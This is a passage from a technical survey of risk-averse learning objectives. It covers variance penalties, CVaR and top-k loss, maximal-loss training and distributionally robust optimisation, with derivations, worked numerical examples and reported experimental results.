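Penalising the variance also gains little if the best model has almost no risk. A loss between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so its variance cannot exceed its mean. Near-perfect models therefore have small variances, and ERM already learns quickly.

More generally, ERM can beat the 1/√n rate if the variance of the excess loss shrinks along with its mean. The excess loss is the difference between a model's loss and the best model's loss on the same sample. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses such a condition for neural networks and points out that it applies to the excess loss, not the raw loss, whose variance can stay large even for the best model. If two models make nearly the same errors on the same noisy samples, most of the noise cancels in the difference. Nothing cancels in the coin-flip example,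 because the excess loss is the coin flip minus 1/2. Its variance is 1/4 − ε², which stays near 1/4 however close the two risks are.

### A penalty that fades with more data

SVP's penalty is the standard deviation times λ/√n. With λ fixed at 2.5, the weight on the standard deviation is 0.25 at 100 samples, 0.025 at 10,000 and 0.0025 at a million. For a finite class, the theory gives no reason to raise λ as the sample grows.

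Of the earlier models, P has a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while Q has a loss of 0.4 on every sample. (P's largest loss is 1.1, but dividing all losses by 1.1 would not change which model scores better.) If λ = 2.5 and the proportions of easy and hard samples stay fixed as the number of samples changes, Q scores better under SVP below about 100 samples and P scores better above that. At a million samples, P's penalty is only 0.001, although its losses are as uneven as before.

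The purpose of SVP is therefore to estimate the risk better, not to equalise the losses. It may select a model with more even losses, especially when data are scarce, but this effect disappears as the estimate improves. Someone who objects to the unevenness itself would have to keep the penalty's total weight fixed by raising λ in proportion to √n, which the excess-risk theorem does not justify.

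### Convex losses, non-convex objective

Maurer and Pontil left open how to minimise the SVP objective efficiently, since it can be non-convex even when every individual loss is convex. The cause is the failure of monotonicity described in the previous section. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss |θ − X|, for a chosen number θ and X equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. This loss is convex in θ for each X, but its standard deviation is not. The standard deviation is about 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, then rises to 1.41 at θ = ±2 and stays constant beyond.

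Adding the mean loss does not necessarily fix this. With the five values treated as a sample, the SVP objective with λ = 2.5 is about 2.14 at θ = 0 but 2.12 near θ = ±0.13. It has two separate minima, whereas the mean loss has one, at zero.

This cannot happen within the monotonicity limit from the previous section, λ ≤ 1, because SVP is then monotone and therefore convex whenever the losses are. But the λ derived from the empirical Bernstein bound is above 1 even for a single model. Shivaswamy and Jebara developed a boosting method that lowers a variance-penalised loss step by step but is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum. Duchi and Namkoong instead replaced the penalty with a convex approximation derived from reweighting the samples.

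### Averaging over a smoothed distribution

Vicinal risk minimisation averages the loss over small clouds around the training points and does not penalise deviation. Chapelle and colleagues use Gaussian clouds in which every point keeps the original label. If the clouds have zero width, the method reduces to ERM. For images, a cloud might consist of shifted or rotated copies of the original.

Averaging the loss over a Gaussian cloud around each sample's features can add a penalty, but that penalty doesn't depend on how uneven the losses are. For a linear model that predicts w · x + b, with squared error as the loss, a cloud with standard deviation σ in each direction adds σ²‖w‖² to the loss on every sample. This is the penalty used in ridge regression to keep coefficients small. It depends only on how steeply the prediction changes with the features, so a model with w = 0, which makes the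 same prediction for everyone, has no penalty however unevenly its losses fall.

Chapelle and colleagues tested the idea mainly on small training sets. On breast cancer data with ten training examples, the error rate was 9.6 per cent with clouds whose widths adapted to the local density of the data, compared with 11.1 per cent for a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. With 80 examples, the rates were 3.7 and 4.0 per cent. Chapelle and colleagues did not have a full theory of why the idea worked. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later derived bounds on its performance on new data.

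### Losses with heavy tails

The bounds behind SVP require losses between 0 and 1. Many losses have no upper limit, and if extreme values are common enough, both the sample average and the sample variance become unreliable. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, show how a single extreme value affects a variance penalty. They estimate an average revenue cautiously, by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the sample average. (Revenue is a negative loss, so this is SVP with the signs reversed.) If one of n revenues is so large that it raises the sample average by d, it also raises the standard deviation by about d√n. When the permitted chance of overestimating the mean is e⁻ᵏ, the penalty then grows by about d√(2k). With k = 10 that is about 4.5d, so the one large revenue lowers the estimate by about 3.5d.

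As long as the variance is finite, the estimator provably exceeds the true mean about as rarely as intended. But its chance of being too low by a fixed amount can fall much more slowly with n than the plain average's. A form of distributionally robust optimisation avoids this overcorrection, although for bounded data it becomes equivalent to the variance penalty as the sample grows.

Holland (2024), in *Robust variance-regularized risk minimization with concomitant scaling*, instead limits the influence of extreme losses and assumes only that the variance is finite. The objective is

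αa + βb + (λb/n) · Σ ρ((ℓᵢ − a)/b), where ρ(x) = √(x² + 1) − 1.

Training fits the model together with a location a and a positive scale b. The function ρ is nearly x²/2 for small x and nearly |x| for large x. Losses whose distance from a is less than about b therefore contribute roughly in proportion to the square of that distance, as in a variance, while extreme losses contribute roughly in proportion to the distance itself. The term βb penalises a large b, so a smaller β gives a larger b and makes the objective more like a variance penalty. Holland sets α = β = β₀/√n, which requires no estimate of the variance.

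This method treats the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as the goal, whereas SVP uses it to reach a lower average loss. In the experiments, λ was ln(n)/√n. If no loss is extreme, minimising over b makes the objective approximately proportional to the mean plus √(2λ/β) standard deviations. With β₀ = 0.9 and 1,000 samples, the weight on the standard deviation is about 4, and it grows slowly with n.

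The first test used 100 points in two classes, with one point moved far from the rest. Holland's method had a mean plus standard deviation no higher than that of ERM, CVaR or distributionally robust optimisation. With linear classifiers on three of four real datasets, it did far better than ERM by the same measure, and at least as well as the best settings of CVaR and distributionally robust optimisation. It did worse on the fourth, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), until Holland adjusted α and β. The objective is still non-convex, and the theory does not guarantee the performance of the trained model.

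Limiting the influence of extreme losses makes sense if they come from corrupted data, like the displaced point in the first test. But if they come from people the model serves very badly, the same limit reduces the weight on those people. The loss vector alone doesn't show which is the case.

### Learning from logged decisions

Much of the later work on variance penalties concerns learning from records of past decisions, where estimates are much more reliable for some candidate policies than for others. Suppose a website showed an article to 1 per cent of visitors and recorded their clicks. To estimate how a new policy that always shows this article would perform, one can weight each recorded click by 1/0.01 = 100. A policy close to the old one has weights near 1 and a reliable estimate, while a very different policy may look excellent because of a few lucky clicks. Swaminathan and Joachims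 therefore added a variance penalty in 2015 and called the method counterfactual risk minimisation. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the penalty requires a pass over the entire dataset, which scales badly.

The theoretical support is also weaker than it may appear. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes such penalties as heuristics that simplify a bound by dropping the terms for the richness of the policy class. It points to newer methods that regularise the weights so that the remaining penalty is the same for every policy, which makes it possible to maximise the estimate without a separate variance term.

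Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, kept the explicit penalty and extended it to a learner that collects new data while learning. In each round their algorithm caps very large weights, estimates every policy's loss and adds a variance penalty. Regret is the total extra loss over T rounds compared with always using the best policy in the class. For policies with finitely many parameters, it can grow as slowly as (log T)² if policies with nearly optimal expected loss also choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the best policy. As this relationship weakens, the rate approaches √T.

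This variance term measures how far the ratios between new and old action probabilities stray from 1. It doesn't include the losses, so a policy can have a large penalty even if everyone's loss under it would be the same.

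## Averaging only the worst losses: CVaR, top-k loss and the ν-SVM

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst part of the loss vector. Unlike sample variance penalisation (SVP), it is convex whenever the individual losses are convex. It also favours even losses just as strongly when the sample is large. However, only a fraction of the samples contribute to training at a time, so CVaR is harder to minimise and estimate than the mean.

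### The worst share of the losses

The tail fraction τ, between 0 and 1, sets what share of the losses counts. If τn is a whole number k, CVaR is the average of the k largest losses. Otherwise, one loss is counted partially. With ten samples and τ = 0.25, CVaR adds the two largest losses and half of the third largest, then divides by 2.5. At τ = 1 it is the mean of all the losses, and for τ ≤ 1/n it is the largest loss. Williamson and Menon relate the mean to Harsanyi's concern for the average person and the largest loss to Rawls's concern for the worst-off.

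For the earlier models P (a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten samples and 1.1 on two) and Q (0.4 on all ten), the values are:

| Tail fraction τ | CVaR of P | CVaR of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.386 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 or less | 1.100 | 0.4 |

At τ = 0.3, for example, the worst three samples average (1.1 + 1.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.767. For τ of at least 0.2, P's CVaR is 0.1 + 0.2/τ. This equals Q's CVaR of 0.4 at τ = 2/3, so Q has the lower CVaR whenever τ is below 2/3. The same holds for a million samples in the same proportions, whereas SVP with λ = 2.5 switches to selecting P at about 100 samples.

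CVaR also has the mean-deviation form, with CVaR minus the mean as the deviation measure. For any τ below 1, CVaR satisfies all seven of Williamson and Menon's axioms. It satisfies monotonicity because raising a loss can never lower the average of the largest losses, though it can leave that average unchanged. At τ = 0.2, P has the same CVaR as a model with a loss of 1.1 on every sample, because the eight losses outside the tail don't affect CVaR.

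### Finding the tail without sorting

Sorting the losses at every training step would be awkward, and it hides the fact that CVaR is convex. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave a more convenient formula in 2000:

CVaR = minimum over c of [ c + (1/τ) · mean of max(ℓᵢ − c, 0) ].

Here c is a threshold, and each loss contributes only its excess over c. To see why the formula holds, suppose τn is a whole number k and pick any c. The average of the k largest losses is c plus the average of their differences from c. Replacing any negative differences with zero cannot lower the total, and neither can adding the excesses of the other n − k samples. The result is c plus the sum of all the excesses divided by k, which is the expression in brackets, so that expression is never below CVaR. The two are equal when c is the k-th largest loss, because then no difference among the top k is negative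 and no other loss exceeds c.

For P at τ = 0.3, the bracket is 1.0 at c = 0, 0.767 at c = 0.1, 0.9 at c = 0.5 and 1.1 at c = 1.1. The minimum is at c = 0.1, the third-largest loss, as the argument implies.

Training minimises the objective over the model's parameters and c together. If each loss is convex in the parameters, each excess is convex in the parameters and c jointly, and so is the whole objective. With c fixed, the objective is an ordinary average of the losses after each is lowered by c and cut off at zero.

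### Top-k loss

In *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017), Fan, Lyu and colleagues arrived at the same objective without mentioning CVaR or fairness. They wanted classifiers that do not sacrifice small clusters of unusual samples. Common losses such as the logistic loss are positive even on samples the model classifies correctly, so under ERM many easy samples can outweigh a few hard ones. Averaging only the k largest losses removes the easy samples from the objective. Fan and colleagues took the threshold formula from a 2003 paper by Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Arie Tamir on minimising sums of the largest values.

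Williamson and Menon identified this average top-k loss as CVaR with each sample in its own group, where the tail fraction is τ = k/n. They write the level of CVaR as α = 1 − τ, so averaging the worst k of m losses requires α = 1 − k/m, but they mistakenly set α = k/m. For model P with k = 3, that level would average the worst seven losses and give 0.386 instead of 0.767. The mistake doesn't affect the objective they train, because their version of the threshold formula correctly divides by 1 − α.

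Fan and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight standard datasets with ten random splits each, choosing k on separate validation data. With the logistic loss, the error rate fell from 20.5 per cent under the average loss to 16.8 per cent on Monk, a set of artificial logic problems, and from 14.3 to 11.7 per cent on Australian credit applications. The gains on the other datasets were about two percentage points or less, with none on Spambase. The maximal loss (k = 1) did worse than the average loss on all eight. Since k = n was among the options, a good validation procedure should rarely do much worse than ERM. The test measured only the overall error rate, so it supports using top-k loss to get better classifiers on average but doesn't show whether top-k loss treats people more evenly.

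### Margins and the ν-SVM

An older method also turns out to be CVaR applied to single samples. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each case a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign. With the true class coded as y = +1 or −1, the margin y·f(x) is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a version in 2000, the ν-SVM, whose main setting is a share ν between 0 and 1. Its objective is

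½‖f‖² − νρ + mean of max(ρ − yᵢ f(xᵢ), 0),

minimised over both f and ρ. The term ½‖f‖² keeps the scores from growing without limit.

If the loss is the negative margin −y·f(x) and c = −ρ in the threshold formula, the last two terms of the ν-SVM objective become ν times CVaR at tail fraction ν. With ν = 0.3, minimising these terms therefore means raising the average margin of the 30 per cent of samples with the smallest margins, regardless of how far the others lie on the right side. Fan and colleagues start from the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), and their top-k version of the SVM is the ν-SVM with ν = k/n under conditions on the scaling of the data and the strength of the penalty on ‖f‖².

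### How small the tail can be

Fan and colleagues also proved limits on τ for classifiers of this kind. Suppose the loss is convex, decreases as the margin grows and equals 1 at a score of zero, as the hinge loss does. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising CVaR assigns every case to its more likely class if τ exceeds the lowest achievable expected loss, which for the hinge loss is twice the lowest achievable error rate. Leaving aside cases where both classes are equally likely, this guarantee fails if τ is below the lowest achievable error rate.

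With the hinge loss, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so a classifier that gets a share τ or more of the samples wrong has a CVaR of at least 1. A model that has learned nothing and gives every sample a score of zero has a CVaR of exactly 1. If no classifier can get below 10 per cent errors, CVaR with the hinge loss is reliable for τ above 0.2, but for τ below 0.1 no classifier can have a lower CVaR than the all-zero model.

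This is the uniform model from the first section. Monotonicity rules it out only when another model is at least as good on every sample and better on at least one in the tail. Here the useful classifier is much better on most samples but worse on the ones it gets wrong, and the tail contains only those.

### The single worst sample

The extreme case is to minimise only the largest loss. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) lists three reasons why people rarely do this. A randomly drawn sample is seldom the worst one, so the usual fast training steps don't work. Extra accuracy on the training samples may not carry over to new cases. And one outlier can make the result meaningless. Suppose a model must predict the same number for ten people. Nine have the value 0, and the tenth is recorded as 10 because of a typing error. Minimising the average absolute error gives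 0, but minimising the largest absolute error gives 5.

Their argument for minimizing the maximal loss applies when some model in the class classifies everything correctly. With m samples and zero-one loss, a maximal loss below 1 means the model makes no training mistakes, whereas an average loss of 1/m allows one. That one mistake may matter if the data mix typical cases with rare ones. They give conditions under which a few rare examples are enough for a model to learn to handle new rare cases, provided it classifies all of those examples correctly.

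To find such a model, they treat training as a game between two players. A sampler picks training samples to make the loss large, and a learner adjusts the model to make it small. The sampler draws uniformly half the time and otherwise in proportion to a weight on each sample. After each draw, it multiplies the sample's weight by a factor that grows with the sample's loss. The final prediction is a majority vote among classifiers taken from random rounds of training. If the learner makes at most C mistakes on any sequence of samples, then with high probability the vote classifies every training sample correctly after roughly m + C rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They estimate that ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs roughly m × C steps.

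Another approach replaces the maximum with a smooth function. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (2021) uses a "softmax" that exceeds the largest of N losses by at most ε/2, where ε is the required accuracy. It proves a near-optimal rate for convex losses that don't change too steeply.

For linear regression, Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, minimise the largest average squared error among known groups. With one sample per group, this is the classical problem of minimising the largest absolute error. The number of steps in a standard interior-point method grows with the square root of the number of groups. In their method, it grows with the cube root of the number of groups or of the features' rank, whichever is smaller. With a million single-sample groups and 100 features, this factor is about 5 instead of 1,000. However,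 their method's step count rises faster than the interior-point method's as the required accuracy increases.

They also study an alternative to τ, which raises each group's root-mean-square error to a power p before averaging. The ordinary average squared error corresponds to p = 2 and the maximum to p → ∞. Unlike a small tail fraction, a large finite p gives every group some influence.

### From two groups to nearly one per sample

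Williamson and Menon first tested CVaR on groups, using a synthetic dataset with two features and the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear models with the squared hinge loss and varied τ from 0.9 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. Over 100 random train-test splits, they measured the error rate with both classes weighted equally and the violation of "equality of opportunity", which is the gap between the groups in the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly.

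Accuracy and the gap both fell as τ decreased, even though the objective only targets differences in the squared hinge loss. On the one split plotted for comparison, the trade-off was generally competitive with that of an earlier fairness method by Michele Donini and colleagues, which was designed to reduce this kind of gap.

However, two groups are a weak test of CVaR. The training objective weights the groups equally, so at any τ of 0.5 or less the whole tail lies in the worse-off group, and the objective equals that group's risk. Five of the nine settings therefore have the same objective, and any differences in their results must come from the optimisation or the tuning.

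In an appendix, they replaced gender with a feature called fnlwgt, which estimates how representative each person in the Adult data is. Its values are nearly all different, so almost every sample became its own group. In histograms, the margins were much more alike at τ = 0.1 than at τ = 0.9, which they say is to be expected from encouraging equal treatment across all individuals.

Similar margins can also mean that the model no longer distinguishes between people. The squared hinge loss is 1 at a score of zero, so the argument about small tails applies to it. Linear classifiers trained in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) got about 15 per cent of the Adult test cases wrong. If no linear model gets below 10 per cent error on the training data, a score of zero for everyone is optimal at τ = 0.1. Williamson and Menon show histograms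 but no error rates for this run, so the run doesn't establish that equalising losses across individuals left a useful classifier.

### Why small batches misjudge the tail

Large models are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of samples. The average loss of a batch is a correct estimate of the overall average loss, on average, whatever the batch size. But averaging the worst τ share of each batch underestimates CVaR on average.

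Suppose 20 per cent of a large population has a loss of 1.1 and the rest has a loss of 0.1, as under model P. With τ = 0.2, the true CVaR is 1.1.

| Batch size | Average estimate of CVaR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

CVaR estimates from mini-batches are too low on average. When a batch has too few hard samples, easy ones fill the rest of its tail and lower the estimate. Batches with too many hard samples don't offset this, because the extra ones don't fit in the tail. With a batch of one, the estimate is that sample's loss, so the method minimises the mean. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) traces the bias to the minimum in the threshold formula. Minimising over the threshold separately for each batch gives minima whose average is lower than the minimum for the whole population.

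Keeping a single threshold c for all batches and updating it along with the model removes this bias. Fan and colleagues do this one sample at a time. If the sample's loss exceeds c, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that loss and raises c by a step proportional to 1 − τ. Otherwise, the loss has no effect on the model, and the algorithm lowers c by a step proportional to τ. The increases and decreases in c balance when a fraction τ of the losses is above c.

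The remaining problem is noise, which Curi and colleagues consider the main obstacle. With τ = 0.01 and a batch of 100, an average of one sample per batch lies in the tail, and 37 per cent of batches contain none. The formula multiplies the gradients of the tail samples by 1/τ, here 100, to make up for their rarity. Even if all tail samples had the same gradient, the standard deviation of the batch estimate would be about as large as the gradient itself. Smaller steps keep training stable but slow it down.

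### Sampling the hard examples more often

As a remedy, Curi and colleagues propose Ada-CVaR, which draws hard samples more often instead of discarding easy ones. It extends the sampler-and-learner game of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler. CVaR is also the largest average loss an adversary can produce by reweighting the samples when no weight may exceed 1/(τn). The sampler in Ada-CVaR plays this adversary. It starts with equal probabilities, and after each draw it raises the drawn sample's weight by an amount that grows with its loss. The cap prevents it from concentrating on a few samples. The learner takes ordinary gradient steps, with no factor of 1/τ. The method reduces to standard training at τ = 1, and to the algorithm for the maximal loss when the tail contains only one sample.

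The sampler's probabilities must stay within the cap, and there are too many possible tails to list. Curi and colleagues instead keep one weight per sample and use a simple formula to convert the weights into approximate probabilities. Drawing a sample then takes time proportional to the logarithm of n.

They prove that after T steps the expected CVaR on the training data exceeds the minimum by an amount of order √(n ln n / T), plus an error for the learner's imperfect optimisation. With 50,000 samples, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 1,100 passes through the data if the hidden constant is 1. Practical training uses far fewer passes, so the guarantee explains little of the method's performance.

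The experiments compared Ada-CVaR with ERM and with the threshold formula on uniformly drawn batches. The table shows the test results for a linear classifier on Adult, with τ = 0.01, and for a neural network on CIFAR-10.

| Data and method | Accuracy | Mean loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ERM | 85% | 0.32 | 3.13 |
| Adult, threshold formula | 71% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Adult, Ada-CVaR | 85% | 0.37 | 1.95 |
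| CIFAR-10, ERM | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10, threshold formula | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, Ada-CVaR | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |

Ada-CVaR matched ERM's accuracy and had a lower CVaR in both cases, though the improvement on CIFAR-10 was small. It also trained faster, reaching 85 per cent training accuracy in 7 passes through the data, compared with 9 for ERM. The threshold formula never got above 70 per cent.

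But the threshold formula had the lowest CVaR, which was the goal. On Adult, its losses are almost exactly ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the logistic loss for every person when a model gives each class a 50 per cent chance. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that its predictions were close to uniform. The small-tail argument predicts this outcome when τ is 1 per cent and the error rate is about 15 per cent. The failure on Adult therefore came more from the objective than from the noisy gradients. Ada-CVaR probably did better there because it stopped well short of the minimum, helped by settings chosen for validation accuracy. On regression tasks, where a model cannot predict uniform class probabilities, the two methods had similar CVaR, and on the real datasets both had lower CVaR than ERM.

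Curi and colleagues also removed examples of the larger class from the training data of eight classification tasks until that class made up 10 per cent of the data, and left the test data unchanged. With τ = 0.1, Ada-CVaR had the highest or joint highest accuracy on seven of the eight tasks. On Splice, a dataset of gene sequences, it scored 84 per cent and ERM scored 50 per cent. However, its accuracy was below 50 per cent on three tasks, so on some of the tasks where it came first, every method did poorly.

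### How much data a tail needs

A low CVaR on the training samples is useful only if it carries over to new cases. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, proved bounds for a family of aggregators that includes the mean and CVaR. For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the CVaR on n samples and the CVaR in the population is, for every model in the class at once, at most

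(1/τ) · [ 2A + M(2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n ].

A is the expected Rademacher average, which measures how well the loss vectors of the class can correlate with random plus and minus signs. It is larger for richer classes and zero for a single fixed model.

The factor 1/τ appears because fewer samples share the weight. Changing one loss by d changes the mean by d/n but can change CVaR by d/(τn). Under this bound, keeping the same margin at τ = 0.1 as at τ = 1 takes 100 times as many samples.

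The bound is looser than necessary when the true CVaR is higher than the training data suggest, which is the direction that matters most. Curi and colleagues cite a 2007 result by David Brown that, for one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most √(5 ln(6/δ)/(τn)). This margin grows only as 1/√τ, so τ = 0.1 needs ten times as much data as τ = 1 for the same margin, as one would expect if only the tail samples carried information. The margins below are for one fixed model, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

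| Tail fraction τ | Lee and colleagues | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.49 |

No loss here exceeds 1, so a margin of 3.9 is uninformative. Even Brown's margin is large at τ = 0.01, where the tail has only 100 samples. The sample CVaR also tends to be too low, even for a model that was not selected for its training losses. As in small batches, this happens because the threshold adapts to the sample.

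Lee and colleagues also show that the average loss of a model trained with CVaR is at most the lowest achievable risk, plus σ/(2τ), plus terms that vanish as n grows. σ is the standard deviation of the loss under the model with the lowest risk. If that model has almost no loss on any sample, σ is close to zero and training with CVaR adds little to the average loss. Otherwise, σ/(2τ) remains in the bound however large n is.

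Their analysis of Maurer and Pontil's example, a constant loss of 1/2 against a coin flip between 0 and 1, shows both sides of this. If ties go to the constant loss, CVaR picks the coin flip only when the share of ones in the sample is below τ/2. With 100 samples, τ = 0.8 and a coin flip whose mean loss is 0.55, CVaR picks the coin flip about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for ERM. But if the coin flip's mean loss were 0.45, CVaR at τ = 0.8 would still usually reject it, even though it would be better on average, and more data would make the rejection more certain.

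Lee and colleagues also show that CVaR exceeds the mean by at most σ/(2τ), which suggests penalising the standard deviation as a simpler way to keep CVaR low. They compared this penalty with minimising CVaR on each batch, using CIFAR-10 with batches of 100 images, tail fractions from 0.2 to 0.8 and ten runs each. The penalty's weight was fixed at 0.5 or 1 and, unlike the SVP penalty's, did not depend on the sample size. At its best point in training, the penalty method reached a test CVaR similar to or lower than that of the batch-CVaR method. After about 40 passes through the data, the batch-CVaR method had a higher test CVaR than plain ERM.

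## Reweighting the samples against the model: distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) treats training as a game. An adversary chooses how much each training sample counts, within a set limit, and the learner picks the model with the smallest weighted loss under the worst such weighting. CVaR corresponds to one choice of limit. A different limit gives an objective that is nearly the same as sample variance penalisation (SVP) but stays convex whenever the individual losses are convex.

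### How the limit determines the aggregator

The adversary gives sample i a weight pᵢ. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and must stay close, in some stated sense, to the uniform weights 1/n. A model's score is

R(ℓ) = maximum of Σ pᵢℓᵢ over all allowed weights.

If the adversary can't change the weights, R is the mean loss and training is ERM. If there is no limit on the changes, the adversary puts all the weight on the sample with the largest loss, and R equals that loss.

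If no weight may exceed 1/(τn), R is CVaR, as in the game behind Ada-CVaR.

The limit can also take the form of a price. Let the adversary maximise

Σ pᵢℓᵢ − (1/t) Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ), with t > 0.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chosen weights and the uniform ones. To find the maximum, let A be the mean of exp(tℓᵢ) and let qᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ)/(nA). Substituting ℓᵢ = (ln(n qᵢ) + ln A)/t turns the adversary's objective into

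(1/t) ln A − (1/t) Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The last sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The best weights are therefore proportional to exp(tℓᵢ), and the score is (1/t) ln A. Tian Li and colleagues studied this objective in 2021 as tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM). The score is close to the mean loss plus t/2 times the variance when t is small, and approaches the largest loss as t grows.

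The table compares three limits. Its last column uses the earlier models P (a loss of 0.1 on eight of ten samples and 1.1 on the other two) and Q (0.4 on all ten).

| Limit on the weights | The adversary's weights | Aggregator | Q scores better than P when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1/(τn) on each | at the cap for the largest losses, zero for the smallest | CVaR | τ < 2/3 |
| χ² ball of size ρ | rise linearly with the loss, cut off at zero | roughly mean plus standard deviation | ρ > 0.3125 |
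| KL price of 1/t | proportional to exp(tℓᵢ) | tilted loss | t > 1.04 |

These limits treat extreme losses differently. If one sample's loss is 10 higher than another's, the tilted loss at t = 1 gives it about 22,000 times as much weight. Under CVaR, its weight can't exceed the cap. The tilted loss also depends on the scale of the losses, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as doubling t. A hard limit on the KL divergence still gives exponential weights, but it avoids this dependence because t adjusts to the losses.

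To train a model this way, one can find the worst weights for the current model, take a gradient step on the reweighted loss, and repeat. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) notes that AdaBoost, an algorithm that repeatedly gives more weight to the samples it gets wrong, fits this framework.

### From the χ² ball to the standard deviation

Duchi and Namkoong limit the weights by

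½ Σ (n pᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Dividing by n gives the χ² divergence between the weights and the uniform ones, so the radius is r = ρ/n. Write m for the mean loss, s for the standard deviation (with n in the denominator) and uᵢ = pᵢ − 1/n for the change in each weight. The changes add up to zero, and the limit becomes Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The weighted loss is then

Σ pᵢℓᵢ = m + Σ uᵢℓᵢ = m + Σ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The vector u has length at most √(2ρ)/n, and the vector of deviations ℓᵢ − m has length s√n. Therefore

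Σ pᵢℓᵢ ≤ m + √(2ρs²/n).

The two sides are equal when the changes in weight are proportional to the deviations, which means

pᵢ = (1/n) · [1 + √(2ρ/n) · (ℓᵢ − m)/s].

This choice is allowed only if no weight is negative. If so, the worst case is exactly the mean plus √(2ρ/n) standard deviations. This is the SVP objective with λ = √(2ρ), except that SVP uses n − 1 in the variance.

For model P, m = 0.3, s = 0.4 and n = 10, so the score is 0.3 + √(0.032ρ). It reaches Q's 0.4 at ρ = 0.3125. The adversary then gives each hard sample a weight of 0.15 and each easy one 0.0875, so the weighted loss is 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.4.

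With more samples in the same proportions, the choice switches from P to Q at ρ = n/32. If ρ stays fixed, P is chosen once n exceeds 32ρ. If the radius r stays fixed instead, the choice does not depend on n, and Q is chosen whenever r is above 1/32. Whether the penalty is for estimation error or for unevenness itself therefore depends on whether the radius shrinks with the sample size.

### What the non-negative weights change

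The formula for P holds up to ρ = 20, where the easy samples' weights reach zero. Beyond that, the worst case stays at 1.1, since no weighted average can exceed the largest loss. The mean-plus-standard-deviation formula keeps rising and gives 1.5 at ρ = 45, which the adversary could reach only by giving each easy sample a weight of −0.05 and each hard sample 0.7.

The standard deviation penalty was non-monotone because it allowed negative weights. Raising the loss of a sample with a negative weight lowers the weighted sum, which is how a model with a loss of 1.1 on every sample could score better than P. With non-negative weights, raising a loss can't lower any of the weighted sums the adversary chooses from, so it can't lower their maximum.

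The same constraint restores convexity. If every loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is any weighted sum with non-negative weights, and so is the maximum over those sums. A negative weight would turn a convex loss into a concave one.

In the earlier example, where the loss is |θ − X| and X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, SVP with λ = 2.5 had two minima, near θ = ±0.13. The corresponding DRO objective, with ρ = 3.125, has a single minimum of about 1.95 at θ = 0.

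When ρ ≤ ½, the two objectives agree for every loss vector, because no loss can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations below the mean and so the weights never become negative. Duchi and Namkoong show that for larger ρ, the DRO score falls short of the formula by at most 2Mρ/n, where M is the width of the range of losses. For a fixed ρ, this bound shrinks as 1/n, while the penalty shrinks only as 1/√n. The gap is zero for any model with s² ≥ 2ρM²/n.

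### Robust training as ERM on other data

When the losses are convex, the robust model also minimises the ordinary average loss on reweighted data. In the earlier example where 90 of 100 loan applicants repay, DRO with ρ = 3.125 predicts a repayment chance of 0.825 for everyone, almost the same as SVP with λ = 2.5. ERM would also predict 0.825 if 17.5 per cent of applicants had defaulted instead of 10 per cent.

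*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) is sceptical about using DRO against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. DRO amounts to minimising the average loss on a well-chosen distribution, so it moves the original problem into the specification of what the adversary may do. The same applies to sample weights, since the mathematics does not show that a dataset with 17.5 per cent defaults is more relevant than the one the lender has.

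### A guarantee for the selected model

Duchi and Namkoong prove a version of Maurer and Pontil's theorem for an objective that one can actually minimise. For linear models with d parameters and losses between 0 and M, the following holds with high probability:

risk of DRO's choice ≤ min over models of [risk + 2√(2ρ · variance/n)] + 11Mρ/n.

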